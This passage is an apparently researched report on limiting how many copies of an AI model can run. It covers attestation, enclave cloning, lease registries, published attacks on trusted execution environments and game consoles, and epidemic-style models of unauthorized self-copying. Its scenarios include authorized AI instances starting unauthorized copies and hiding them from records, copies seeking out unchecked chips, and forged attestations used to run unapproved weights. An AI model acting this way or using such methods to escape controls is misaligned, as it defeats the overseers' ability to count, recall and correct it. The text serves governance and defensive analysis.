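Approved software can behave badly. Jin and colleagues tested a safety filter on toxic chat messages, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe ones, so a valid proof that the filter ran is weak evidence that an answer is safe. They also warn that a malicious developer could study the public filter and find ways around it while still presenting valid proofs.

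Remote attestation is weakest at showing that no unapproved models are running. Each attestation covers only one machine, so if a server running unapproved weights does not respond to the verifier, attestations from other servers will not reveal it. To rule out unapproved models, a regulator would need a list of every chip capable of running them and would have to treat a missing attestation as a violation.

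### Adding a GPU

GPUs are the most common AI accelerators. The host processor sends a GPU its programs and weights, so the verifier needs attestations from both the processor and the GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains how this works with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, as part of a design for running AI on machines whose administrators may be hostile.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) shield a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the server that hosts it. A separate Intel component signs the virtual machine's measurement with a certified attestation key. Software inside the virtual machine then requests a report from the GPU in the same way, by sending it a nonce. The GPU derives an attestation key when it starts and certifies it with a permanent identity key built into the device. It uses the attestation key to sign a report containing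 the nonce and measurements of its state. The virtual machine checks the certificates and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any have been cancelled. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware and compares them with the report entry by entry.

The processor and GPU also have to protect the data that passes between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that encrypts the link between processor and GPU and the links between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for this protected mode only after the certificates and reports pass their checks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that the host could not read the commands sent to the GPU but could see their headers, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. An untrusted host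 may therefore have some influence over how the software runs, even when both chips have the right software.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver. Evidence about the weights comes from software in the virtual machine, so the verifier depends on the processor to learn which model is running. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing many such machines, therefore calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor". If the processor's protection fails, even an accurate GPU report does not identify the model.

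In 100 trials on an Intel server with one NVIDIA H200, *EnclaveX* found that attesting both chips took 1.16 seconds on average. The real figure could differ, because the server was a pre-production machine and the test skipped one signature check and any GPU measurements that the checking software did not recognise. Running in confidential mode slows the server far more than attesting does. With a small Llama model of 8 billion weights, the throughput overhead was between 35% and 63%, mostly because moving data between the chips requires extra encrypted copies. The overhead shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once.

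Not every cloud service offers attestation to its customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that Google sells confidential virtual machines but does not offer this protection through the interface customers use to query Gemini. According to the review, companies could adapt existing systems to comply if a regulator demanded attested inference within two or three years.

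### Two identical copies look the same

Attestation proves even less about how many copies are running. One set of weights in memory can serve many instances. In the tests reported in *EnclaveX*, a single GPU handled up to 64 requests at once, and a measurement of the loaded software would be the same for one request as for 64. A developer could write a limit on instances into the serving program, and the measurement would then cover that limit. This would cap the instances per loaded program, but an operator could load the program more than once.

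The clearest evidence on this problem comes from Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that shields single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Each shielded region, called an enclave, is part of a processor, whereas the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves are parts of a building. An SGX statement gives two identities, a hash of the program and the identity of its developer. If an operator starts the same program twice on one machine, both enclaves have the same two identities. Intel acknowledges that nothing in the hardware distinguishes them.

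When an enclave saves data to disk, SGX encrypts it with a key that depends on the machine and the enclave's identity, so every copy of the enclave on that machine can decrypt it. If a model developer attests one enclave and gives it the key to some encrypted weights, and the enclave saves that key, the other copies can use it too. SGX prevents an operator from decrypting the saved data on another machine, or from duplicating the live memory of a running enclave. Within one machine, only memory and processing power limit the number of copies.

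*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications built on SGX and found 14 vulnerable to cloning attacks. Nine of the 14 were databases or similar data stores, where clones can show different users different versions of the same records. Eleven of the 14 had no protection against cloning. The other three used monotonic counters, which can only go up. A counter lets an enclave reject an old saved state, but it doesn't show how many enclaves have loaded the latest one.

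The share of vulnerable applications, about 20%, understates the problem for controlling AI copies, because Briongos and colleagues counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could gain something by exploiting its state. By that test, none of the seven machine-learning applications in their sample was vulnerable. But under a cap on copies, running an extra copy is a violation even if it behaves exactly like the first.

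### Why somebody else has to keep count

An enclave gets its information about the outside world through the operating system, which the machine's operator may control. If the operator keeps two clones apart, they have no obvious way to detect each other. Most remedies therefore add a trusted third party, an outside person or system that detects when a second copy appears. Of the 72 SGX applications, 11 relied on a trusted third party, and nine of those used a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

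In *EnclaveX*, the third party is a central service, which itself runs in a TEE so that users can attest it. Once a virtual machine passes attestation, the service gives it a signing key and marks it as attested, so that a duplicate cannot pose as the original.

A third party can also be cloned. ROTE, a research system, protects enclaves with a group of other enclaves on different machines. An operator can defeat it by cloning the group during setup, so ROTE needs a trusted administrator at the start. Its successor, NARRATOR, replaces the administrator with a blockchain, which is another third party.

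Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, studied 29 systems that combine blockchains with TEEs, and found that each remedy for cloning had a drawback. If the ledger puts every change in order, clones cannot end up in different states, but the enclave cannot work faster than the ledger. A fixed group of users can compare what they see, but adding or removing members is hard. An enclave can create a temporary identity each time it starts, which distinguishes it from its clones, but somebody has to keep track of the identities. Three networks already in production, Ten, Phala and the Secret Network, were still vulnerable to cloning, and Wilde and colleagues reported the flaws to the networks' developers.

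Chipmakers could build the protection into the firmware, the hardware's low-level software. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) presents Keyfort, which does this for small devices based on RISC-V, an open processor design, and needs only a one-time set-up. Users then have to trust whoever supplies the firmware. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Keyfort as part of the technical basis for a rule that would tie each of the most capable models to attested instances and prevent unauthorized copying. However, Gomes reports that Keyfort can move an enclave between devices with a pause of 0.7 seconds only for enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of saved state, a tiny fraction of what a large model uses.

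*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) presents CloneBuster, which detects cloned enclaves without any outside party. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. Identical enclaves store data in the same part of the cache and keep checking whether it is still there. If two are running, they push out each other's data.

The number of cache slots each enclave fills determines how many copies are allowed. In a cache with 16 slots per set, an enclave that fills 12 cannot share the set with a clone, because together they would need 24. If each enclave fills 6, two copies fit, but a third would need 18 slots in total and trigger the alarm. In tests, CloneBuster reached an F1 score of up to 0.999 (a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) and slowed the application by at most 4%.

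CloneBuster works against a hostile operating system but not against a dishonest cloud company, which could misreport what processor it uses. Briongos, Soriente and colleagues also leave open whether it detects every way of interrupting the enclaves to hide them from each other. Its main limitation is that it cannot detect copies on other machines, because separate machines have separate caches. An operator with a thousand servers could run one copy on each undetected.

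### A lease for every copy

Limiting the total number of running copies therefore requires a registry. Suppose a registry allows at most one million running copies of a model, and each copy has to renew its permission every 24 hours.

When a copy starts, its loader creates a new key pair and keeps the private key only in shielded memory. It sends the registry an attestation statement that includes the public key. The registry checks the statement, confirms that fewer than a million leases are in force, and signs a lease that names the public key and an expiry time. The loader runs the model only while it holds a valid lease. A clone of the program would create different keys and need its own lease, as with the temporary identities that Wilde and colleagues describe.

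Checking renewals takes little computing power. A million renewals a day is about 12 per second, and at the 5 milliseconds per check that Jin and colleagues measured, checking them would take about 6% of one processor core's time.

The registry must not give a copy's place to another copy until the first copy's lease expires. If an operator reports that a copy crashed two hours after renewing, the copy may still be running without a connection, so the registry has to wait the remaining 22 hours. This rule keeps the number of valid leases to a million at most. It also keeps the number of running copies within that limit, provided that every machine enforces the leases and every loader serves one instance.

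A copy cut off from the registry can keep working until its lease expires. If the connection fails at a random moment, the copy has 12 hours left on average and 24 at most. In that time it can do anything its machine allows, and the registry cannot recall it. The same delay applies when a developer withdraws a dangerous version. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, half a million copies will still be running 12 hours after the registry stops renewing them. One-hour leases would stop them all within an hour, but an hour-long registry failure would then stop every copy in the world.

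The cut-off copy also needs a clock that its operator cannot stop, or the lease might never expire. Only some TEEs supply one, as *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* notes. A lease could also limit work. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes a licence that names a model, a period and a budget in units that hardware can count, such as operations or tokens. A copy with 10 million tokens left could produce no more than that, even with its clock stopped. The hardware could not detect whether the text was harmful.

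Gomes suggests a more lenient version for places without a steady connection, such as military systems. The chip checks its licence offline, and the owner renews it when a connection or physical delivery is available. A missed check-in restricts what the hardware can do but does not shut it down at once. This keeps essential services running but weakens the cap, because copies on chips with expired licences also keep running. If they dropped to 1% of normal speed, as in the RAND scheme, a million of them would still do as much work as 10,000 full-speed copies.

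Whoever runs the registry controls which copies may run and how many. Even if the developer has signed version 8, no copy of it can start without a lease, and the registry can end any copy within a day by refusing to renew its lease. The registry can also raise the limit. If the limit were one million, a dishonest registry could still issue two million leases, and each would look valid to the machine that received it. Cloning the registry could have the same result, because two registries with the same signing key and separate lists could each issue a million leases. Publishing every lease in a shared ledger would let outsiders check the total, but the registry would still decide who gets a lease.

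### Could physics forbid copying?

All these schemes rely on hardware and institutions because no law of nature prevents anyone from copying a file. Quantum physics does forbid copying some other kinds of information.

Any two quantum states have an overlap s, a number from 0 for states that a measurement can always tell apart to 1 for identical states. No physical process that keeps a system isolated can change the overlap. A copying machine would turn each state into two of the same, and the overlap of the resulting pairs would be s × s. The machine could therefore work for both states only if

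s = s²,

which is true only when s is 0 or 1. If two states overlap by 0.5, their copied pairs would have to overlap by 0.25, so no machine can copy both. Two different computer files correspond to states with an overlap of 0, which is why copying them is always possible.

In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy protection, in which the seller would encode a program in a quantum state that lets the buyer run it but not turn it into two working copies. To limit an AI to a million copies, the approver could prepare a million such states and would not need a registry to enforce the limit.

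Every machine would need a quantum computer that could run an entire large model and protect its state from disturbance for as long as the copy was in service. Nobody could back up the copy, so a hardware fault would destroy it permanently. The approver would also need instructions for preparing the quantum states. If these were stored in an ordinary file, a thief could copy it and prepare as many states as the hardware allowed.

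Copy protection also fails for any program whose behaviour a user can work out from its answers, because the user can then write a new program that behaves the same way. A user could collect many answers from an AI model and train an ordinary model to imitate them. The imitation might be imperfect, but quantum physics would not prevent anyone from copying it.

Today's model weights are ordinary numbers. A chip can read them without changing them, and it must copy them from storage into memory to run the model. Encoding an existing model in quantum states would not help, because the original file would still run on ordinary chips.

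## How well have signed-code systems withstood attack?

Signature checks and attestation rely on hardware that follows its maker's rules even when someone else owns it. Server processors and game consoles have had to do this for years, and people have persistently attacked both. Attackers have mostly bypassed the signatures through the memory, the power supply or a mistake in the start-up code, and have seldom broken the mathematics behind them. A machine's owner is best placed to carry out these attacks.

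### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on the trusted execution environments in current Intel and AMD server processors. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), describes a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which the machine's owner already has but an outsider would struggle to get.

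The attack exploits repetition in the encrypted data without breaking the encryption itself. These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result until the key changes. If a machine only ever answers yes or no, somebody who has once matched each encrypted answer to its meaning can read all the later ones. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption at every write. Intel dropped that protection from the server version when it raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

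Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, using Intel machines with every security update installed. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign a statement that any computer was running whatever software they chose. The statement would pass all three of the verifier's checks.

NVIDIA's protection for GPUs failed too, because it relies on the processor's attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. An operator who did the same could attest to approved weights while running others. A developer who sends decryption keys only to attested machines could also unknowingly send them to an unprotected one.

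Chuang and colleagues also attacked the Secret Network, one of the systems that Wilde and colleagues had found open to cloning. All its validators, the computers that maintain its ledger, share one master key. By attacking a single machine, Chuang and colleagues obtained that key and with it the whole network's confidential data. Encrypted weights that share one decryption key would be exposed in the same way.

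WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks announced only weeks before TEE.fail, also used a device on the memory connection, but SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that they worked only against older DDR4 memory. When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside research.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a repair. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors by updating their microcode (low-level internal instructions). Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to stay viable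 for the foreseeable future.

The security specialist Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these technologies are supposed to protect against. Whether he is right depends on the customer. A bank that trusts a cloud company's guards but worries about intruders in its software may find it reasonable for vendors to exclude physical attacks. But copy authority must also bind the company that owns the data centre, a case the vendors exclude.

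### Repairs and new flaws in 2026

Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for hardware that resists these attacks, and proposes checking who manages each machine instead. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of every processor it runs. During attestation, the verifier checks that the number in the processor's statement matches one of those certificates. This check adds about 5 milliseconds. A thief using a key taken from a processor at home would fail, because the organisation never certified that processor. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements.

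Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The organisation is responsible for guarding them and for buying from safe suppliers. The certificate identifies which organisation is guarding the machines, so it is useful only if the verifier trusts that organisation to guard them.

Not every break needs a screwdriver. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, took the root attestation secret from AMD's Milan server processors, the first generation with its SEV-SNP protection for virtual machines, using software alone. AMD had designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware could not compromise newer versions. Each firmware version receives its own secret, and the chip computes the secrets in a chain that runs downwards from the root:

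secret for version v − 1 = h(secret for version v),

where h is a hash function. Firmware at version 7 can compute the secret for version 6, but it cannot work backwards to version 8. Anyone who has the root can compute them all, and can then sign a statement that the chip runs the newest firmware while it runs something else.

Shen and Qin reached the root secret by combining a flaw in the read-only start-up code with weak protection of the fuses that store it. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an operator has and a remote intruder might gain. AMD had acknowledged the start-up flaw in 2021 without publishing details. When Shen and Qin reported the complete attack in April 2026, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on an earlier one that used an already disclosed flaw. But nobody can rewrite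 the read-only code in chips already sold, so a cautious verifier may have to stop accepting that generation.

Other flaws were easier to repair. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes one that let an administrator interfere with protected virtual machines. New firmware fixes it, and the attestation statement includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject machines without the update. In April, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledged research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from how a protected virtual machine used shared parts of the processor. Intel said software inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed fixes for an attack that required physical access. AMD regards such attacks as outside its threat model, so vendors can evidently go further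 than they promise when a firmware update is enough.

Signature checks have failed at least once. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check microcode signatures. Attackers could construct a second file that fit the same signature, which let them load microcode that AMD had never approved, beneath every other check on the machine. AMD has since issued updates with higher version numbers. The same timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

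### Game consoles

Games consoles are the longest test of signed code against the people who own the hardware. A console must block unsigned software for years while its owner has physical access to it. Many owners want to get around this restriction, some to copy games and others to run their own programs.

Attackers have broken Microsoft's Xbox 360 more than once. According to TechSpot, a hardware attack known as the Reset Glitch Hack compromised it years ago, and its defences have kept weakening since. Rob (2026) reports in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that a developer called Grimdoomer published a lasting, software-only break in October 2026, some 20 years after the console's release. The break gets past the hypervisor, the program that supervises everything else on the machine.

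The Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, did far better. Microsoft's engineers had studied how earlier models failed, and one of them, Tony Chen, publicly explained the new defences in 2019 (Pure Xbox, 2026). According to TechSpot, the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences came in March 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, calls it an impressive feat. Gaasedelen briefly disturbed the chip's power supply to make the read-only start-up code skip some of its own protections. This gave him full control, and he read out the keys stored in the chip.

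Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles. However, only the original 2013 model is vulnerable, according to XboxDynasty's *Xbox One*, because later models have additional safeguards against this attack. XboxDynasty also reports that only about one try in a million succeeds and that a test can run for days. Those odds protect the console less than they seem to. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

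1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a million tries and a 95% chance in three million, and a machine can make the tries unattended. A chip that disabled itself after 1,000 failed starts would cut the attacker's chance to about 0.1%, if the attack could not also interfere with the count of failed starts.

Petrie and Aarne expect an AI chip to stay useful for developing leading models for only three or four years. A chip that withstood attack for twelve years, as the Xbox One did, could therefore enforce a rule for as long as the chip was useful for that work.

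The comparison is less encouraging for two reasons. First, nobody knows whether someone broke the Xbox One earlier and kept quiet, and a state that broke an AI chip would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Second, a console maker can tolerate some piracy, and attackers had little to gain beyond games, repairs and reputation. A chip that controlled access to the most capable AI models would attract intelligence agencies with their own semiconductor laboratories.

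### Does AI change the odds?

People have started using AI tools to hack consoles. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that somebody had broken the protections of Nintendo's newest console, which had been on sale for little more than a year, with help from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The break still had limitations, and an ordinary owner could not carry it out with one click. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes amateurs with AI-enabled tools undermining the whole idea of locked-down consoles, and mentions people modifying their PlayStation 5s. Some of this activity involves games rather than hardware, such as ports of the original *Halo* to phones and web browsers, and provides little evidence about signature checks.

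The Milan attack suggests that AI could help attackers most by reading machine code, which is slow, skilled work. Shen and Qin started from old AMD security bulletins that named flaws without explaining them, then worked through undocumented firmware to find out what had gone wrong. If AI systems can do much of this work, chipmakers will get less protection from keeping their designs secret, and attackers may be able to use each published fix to attack unpatched machines sooner.

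The same skill is at least as useful to a chip's designers, who have the source code and can correct mistakes before making any chips. In human reviews of this kind, AMD and Google found multiple flaws in the firmware of AMD's security processor before the first release of SEV-SNP, and an outside researcher found more after AMD published part of the code in 2023. Software can do part of the search alone. Ansari cites research in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in the TEEs of small embedded chips that people had previously found only by manual analysis. Those tools, which were not language models, systematically analysed a program's possible behaviour. AI systems could repeat such a review for every draft of a design, write the repairs and check that old flaws had not returned.

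Attackers have an advantage against code that is permanently fixed in a chip, because they can search it with newer AI than its designers had. If a chip is finished in 2027, its designer can check the start-up code only with the AI of that year, while an attacker in 2032 can use five more years of progress. Firmware is less exposed because its maker can keep searching for bugs and sending out updates. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the read-only code very small and to check it much more strictly than the rest. The memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited is also fixed in the hardware, but its weakness came from a known trade-off between security and speed, so finding more bugs would not have removed it.

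Physical attacks still require someone to handle the machine. AI could help that person choose a target and interpret the measurements. The skill to carry out these attacks is rare, but AI might make it common among people who already have access.

### The case for tamper-evident hardware

The hardware is still useful despite these attacks, because most of them required the owner's or operator's privileges. A remote attacker cannot attach a device to a server's memory connection, and a thief who has only the weights file lacks those privileges on any approved machine. Each attestation key belongs to one processor, so once the maker learns that a key has been stolen, it can cancel that processor's certificates, and verifiers will then reject the key.

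Ansari argues that the right security standard depends on the attacker. Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware and secure boot can deal with many of those. Well-funded groups outside government could attempt selective physical attacks, so circumvention has to cost them more than compliance. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari argues that they could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and that the greater danger from states is a hidden flaw added during manufacture.

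Ansari therefore asks for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware against states, because no chip has been shown to withstand every attack. An attack on a tamper-evident chip may succeed, but it leaves traces that an inspector can find later, for example in a cross-section of the chip or in a mismatch with a registry. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with seals, cameras and accounts of nuclear material. The agency can't prevent a state from diverting uranium, but a state that does so runs a serious risk of discovery.

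### When the owner is the attacker

If the company or state that owns the chips and runs the data centre wants to start unauthorized copies, the difficulty of remote attack is irrelevant. The owner can spend weeks with a machine, try again after every failure and switch off any alarm that reports to the owner's staff.

Revocation also becomes much weaker, because it cannot begin until somebody discovers the theft. An owner who has extracted a key from its own processor will not report it, and the certificates that Sakurai proposes come from the same owner. A registry could look for signs of misuse, such as a key being used to request leases for 640 instances when its processor can serve at most 64. An owner who stayed within that limit would not trigger the check, and could run more copies elsewhere without requesting leases if it had chips that did not enforce them.

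That leaves inspection, which works well against large-scale tampering. Suppose the owner has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random, with a test that never misses. If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only ten, their chance is about 3%, and they would need to examine about 26,000 chips to raise it to 95%.

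How many chips the owner has to alter depends on the safeguard. If each chip refuses unsigned weights by itself, the owner must defeat the check on every chip it wants to misuse, so running many unauthorized copies requires altering many chips. Ansari's argument fits this case best. With attestation, one extracted key can support false statements about many machines until somebody cancels it. A single leak is enough to defeat encryption of the weights. Inspectors would have to examine 95,000 of 100,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one.

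TEE.fail attacks the connection between the processor and its memory, so a tamper-evident seal on the processor alone might show nothing after the owner removed the attack device. A sealed enclosure like the one in the flexHEG design would have to contain the memory as well, or the processor would have to encrypt its memory so that writing the same data twice doesn't produce the same ciphertext.

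Inspectors need powers that the owner cannot withdraw. They must be able to arrive at short notice, choose the chips themselves and take some away to cut open. Ansari rates ordinary physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding AI audit that the review describes, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The nuclear agency also works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down their facilities remotely.

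Even a successful inspection finds unauthorized copies only after they have started running. If inspectors visit once a year, an owner who starts unauthorized copies at a random time has six months on average before the next visit. Someone must then be willing and able to impose a penalty based on the inspectors' evidence. Cancelling a small operator's keys would be easy, but cancelling the keys of an operator that ran most of the world's AI systems would stop most of the world's AI work.

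## Does a single unauthorized copy defeat the scheme?

A single unauthorized copy defeats the scheme if the aim is to prevent any from ever running. If the aim is only to prevent unauthorized copies from starting a lasting chain of copies, a society can tolerate many breaches, provided it stops most copies before they lead to others.

Preventing every unauthorized copy is not achievable with a large population of chips. If each of ten million chips has a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting an unauthorized copy, ten such copies will start in an average year, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. The record of attacks on signed code also gives little reason to expect perfect security. Preventing every copy still matters where one could do irreversible harm, for instance by publishing decrypted weights. But the original reason for wanting copy authority was natural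 selection among AI systems, which requires lineages that persist.

### How far one breach spreads

The mathematics goes back to Francis Galton's work on why family names die out. Let R be the average number of further copies that an unauthorized copy leads to before somebody stops it. Those copies lead to R² more on average, then R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first copy, is

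1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R),

and the line is certain to die out eventually. If R is above 1, the line may die out early by bad luck or may last. It dies out only if the lines of all the first copy's offspring do. Let q be the chance of that. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a fixed average, then

q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

For R = 1.5 the solution is about 0.42, so a breach has a 58% chance of founding a lasting line.

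| R | Average copies per breach | Chance that one breach founds a lasting line | Chance that at least one of five independent breaches does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit in the model | 18% | 62% |
| 1.5 | No limit in the model | 58% | 99% |

Applying these figures to AI copies is only an illustration, because the real value of R is unknown. Researchers disagree about whether current models could copy themselves without help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, weighs two 2025 studies with conflicting results. Neither showed a model that kept replicating by itself while acquiring resources and avoiding detection. In May, however, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported laboratory tests in which publicly available models did copy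 themselves. Even without this ability, R can exceed 1 if people or authorized AI systems start the copies.

### What sets R

Computer security researchers have used the same model for worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without human help. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi considered a worm that tries internet addresses at random in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*. If each infected machine makes M attempts and a share p of addresses belongs to vulnerable machines, then R = M × p. The worm is certain to die out only if M is at most 1/p.

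Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, could infect about 360,000 machines among some 4.3 billion addresses, so it would die out if each infected machine made fewer than 11,930 attempts to infect others. With a cap of 10,000 attempts per machine, Sellke and colleagues calculated a 99% chance that fewer than 360 machines would ever be infected. The cap applies to total attempts, so spreading them over weeks doesn't get around it. It also works without anyone knowing which machines are infected.

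For an AI model, an attempt would mean trying to start another copy on some machine. The number of attempts depends on how quickly the first copy can make them and how long it runs before somebody stops it. The Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated similar worms and found that, to contain them, defences would have to react automatically within minutes and block nearly all paths across the internet.

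AI models are much larger than computer worms, which gives defenders more time. If an SL5 enclave limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, defenders would have more than eleven days to find an unauthorized copy before it could send one terabyte of weights outside.

Detection helps only if somebody can act on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a self-copying population of agents has spread across many organisations, no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. A copy that nobody can stop keeps trying to copy itself, so R can exceed 1 even if attempts rarely succeed. Before the agents spread that far, the organisation deploying them can limit their number, computing resources and total spending, which would work much like Sellke's cap.

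Authorized instances could raise R by helping unauthorized copies. An instance that manages servers could start an unauthorized copy, leave it out of the records, or reveal which machines lack the signature check. If all authorized instances come from one master version, a forged instruction that deceives one will probably deceive many.

### Unchecked chips and weak chips

The share of attempts that succeed depends mainly on how many chips do not enforce signatures. Suppose an unauthorized copy tries ten machines a day, chosen at random, and runs for ten days. Let u be the share of machines without the check, and e the chance that the check fails on a machine that has it. Then

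R = 100 × [u + (1 − u) × e].

With 2% of machines unchecked and a check that fails once in a thousand attempts, R is about 2.1.

| Change from the starting case | R |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| The check never fails on chips that have it | 2.0 |
| The unchecked share falls from 2% to 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Defenders stop each copy after 4 days instead of 10 | 0.8 |

Even perfect security on the checked chips would barely change the result, because nearly all successful attempts use unchecked ones. Replacing three-quarters of the unchecked chips with checked ones brings R well below 1. Having checks on all hardware therefore matters more than the strength of any one chip, but this is hard to achieve while older accelerators remain in use.

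The example assumes that a copy tries machines at random, which favours the defenders. A copy that could find out which data centres still used old chips would try those first. Far more than 0.5% of its attempts could then succeed, even though only 0.5% of machines lack the check, so the last unchecked chips could matter a great deal.

Chip strength matters again when many chips share a flaw. Suppose the unchecked share is down to 0.5%, and somebody then finds a way around the check on a chip model that makes up a tenth of all machines. If copies can exploit the flaw through software alone, every machine with that chip counts as unchecked until the maker repairs it, and R jumps from 0.6 to more than 10. A flaw in read-only code, like the one in AMD's Milan processors, would stay until the owners replaced the chips. Moore and colleagues observed something similar about the internet in 2003,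 when so many machines ran the same software that one flaw could expose huge numbers of them.

Even an unauthorized line that lasts can grow only as far as its hardware allows. In the model that Moore and colleagues used, a computer worm's growth is proportional to i(1 − i), where i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected. Growth is nearly exponential at first and stops when no vulnerable machines are left. Similarly, if the unchecked chips can run 5,000 copies in total, an unauthorized line can reach at most 5,000 unless it gets past the check elsewhere or obtains new chips. The number of unchecked chips that remain therefore affects both whether a line lasts and how much it can do.

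### What an average hides

Even with a low R, some lines of copies grow large. At R = 0.9 with Poisson offspring, 41% of breaches lead to no further copy and more than half end with one or two copies in all, but about one in 60 leads to more than 100. Defenders who prepared for the average of ten would regularly face far more copies than that. Moore and colleagues designed for unusually bad outcomes for the same reason. After four hours, their simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs.

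Copies would probably also differ in their opportunities to spread. Most might run on isolated machines, while a few might have access to a large data centre. In infectious disease, *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that this kind of variation makes large outbreaks possible even when R is below 1, although they still end.

*Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) estimates that R was 0.30 for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, with most patients infecting nobody and a few infecting several people. If AI copies varied as much and R were 1.5, a breach would have only about a 19% chance of starting a lasting line of copies, compared with 58% in the Poisson case, because more lines would end with their first copy. Repeated breaches would still be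 likely to start at least one lasting line, with a 65% chance after five.

Their method also suggests a way to monitor R. The best estimate depends only on the average size of a completed line:

R = 1 − 1/(average size).

If investigators found 200 unconnected lines containing 500 copies in total, the average line would have 2.5 copies and R would be 0.6. They could calculate this without knowing which copy had started which. For monkeypox, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith got the same value of R from outbreak sizes as from detailed tracing of who infected whom. An unusually large line could be a sign that R had risen, but investigators who ignored the natural unevenness would raise too many false alarms.

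Hidden copies would distort the estimate of R. Investigators would underestimate R if they found a line but missed half its members, and overestimate it if they missed mostly single copies, which are the easiest to overlook.

### Lines that change before they die out

So far R has been fixed within each line, but a line with R below 1 can change into one with R above 1 before it dies out. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) showed how this affects diseases that jump from animals to people. Raising R while it stays below 1 cannot cause an epidemic directly, but it leads to more infections, each of which gives the pathogen another chance to adapt. This can markedly raise the probability that the disease eventually establishes itself.

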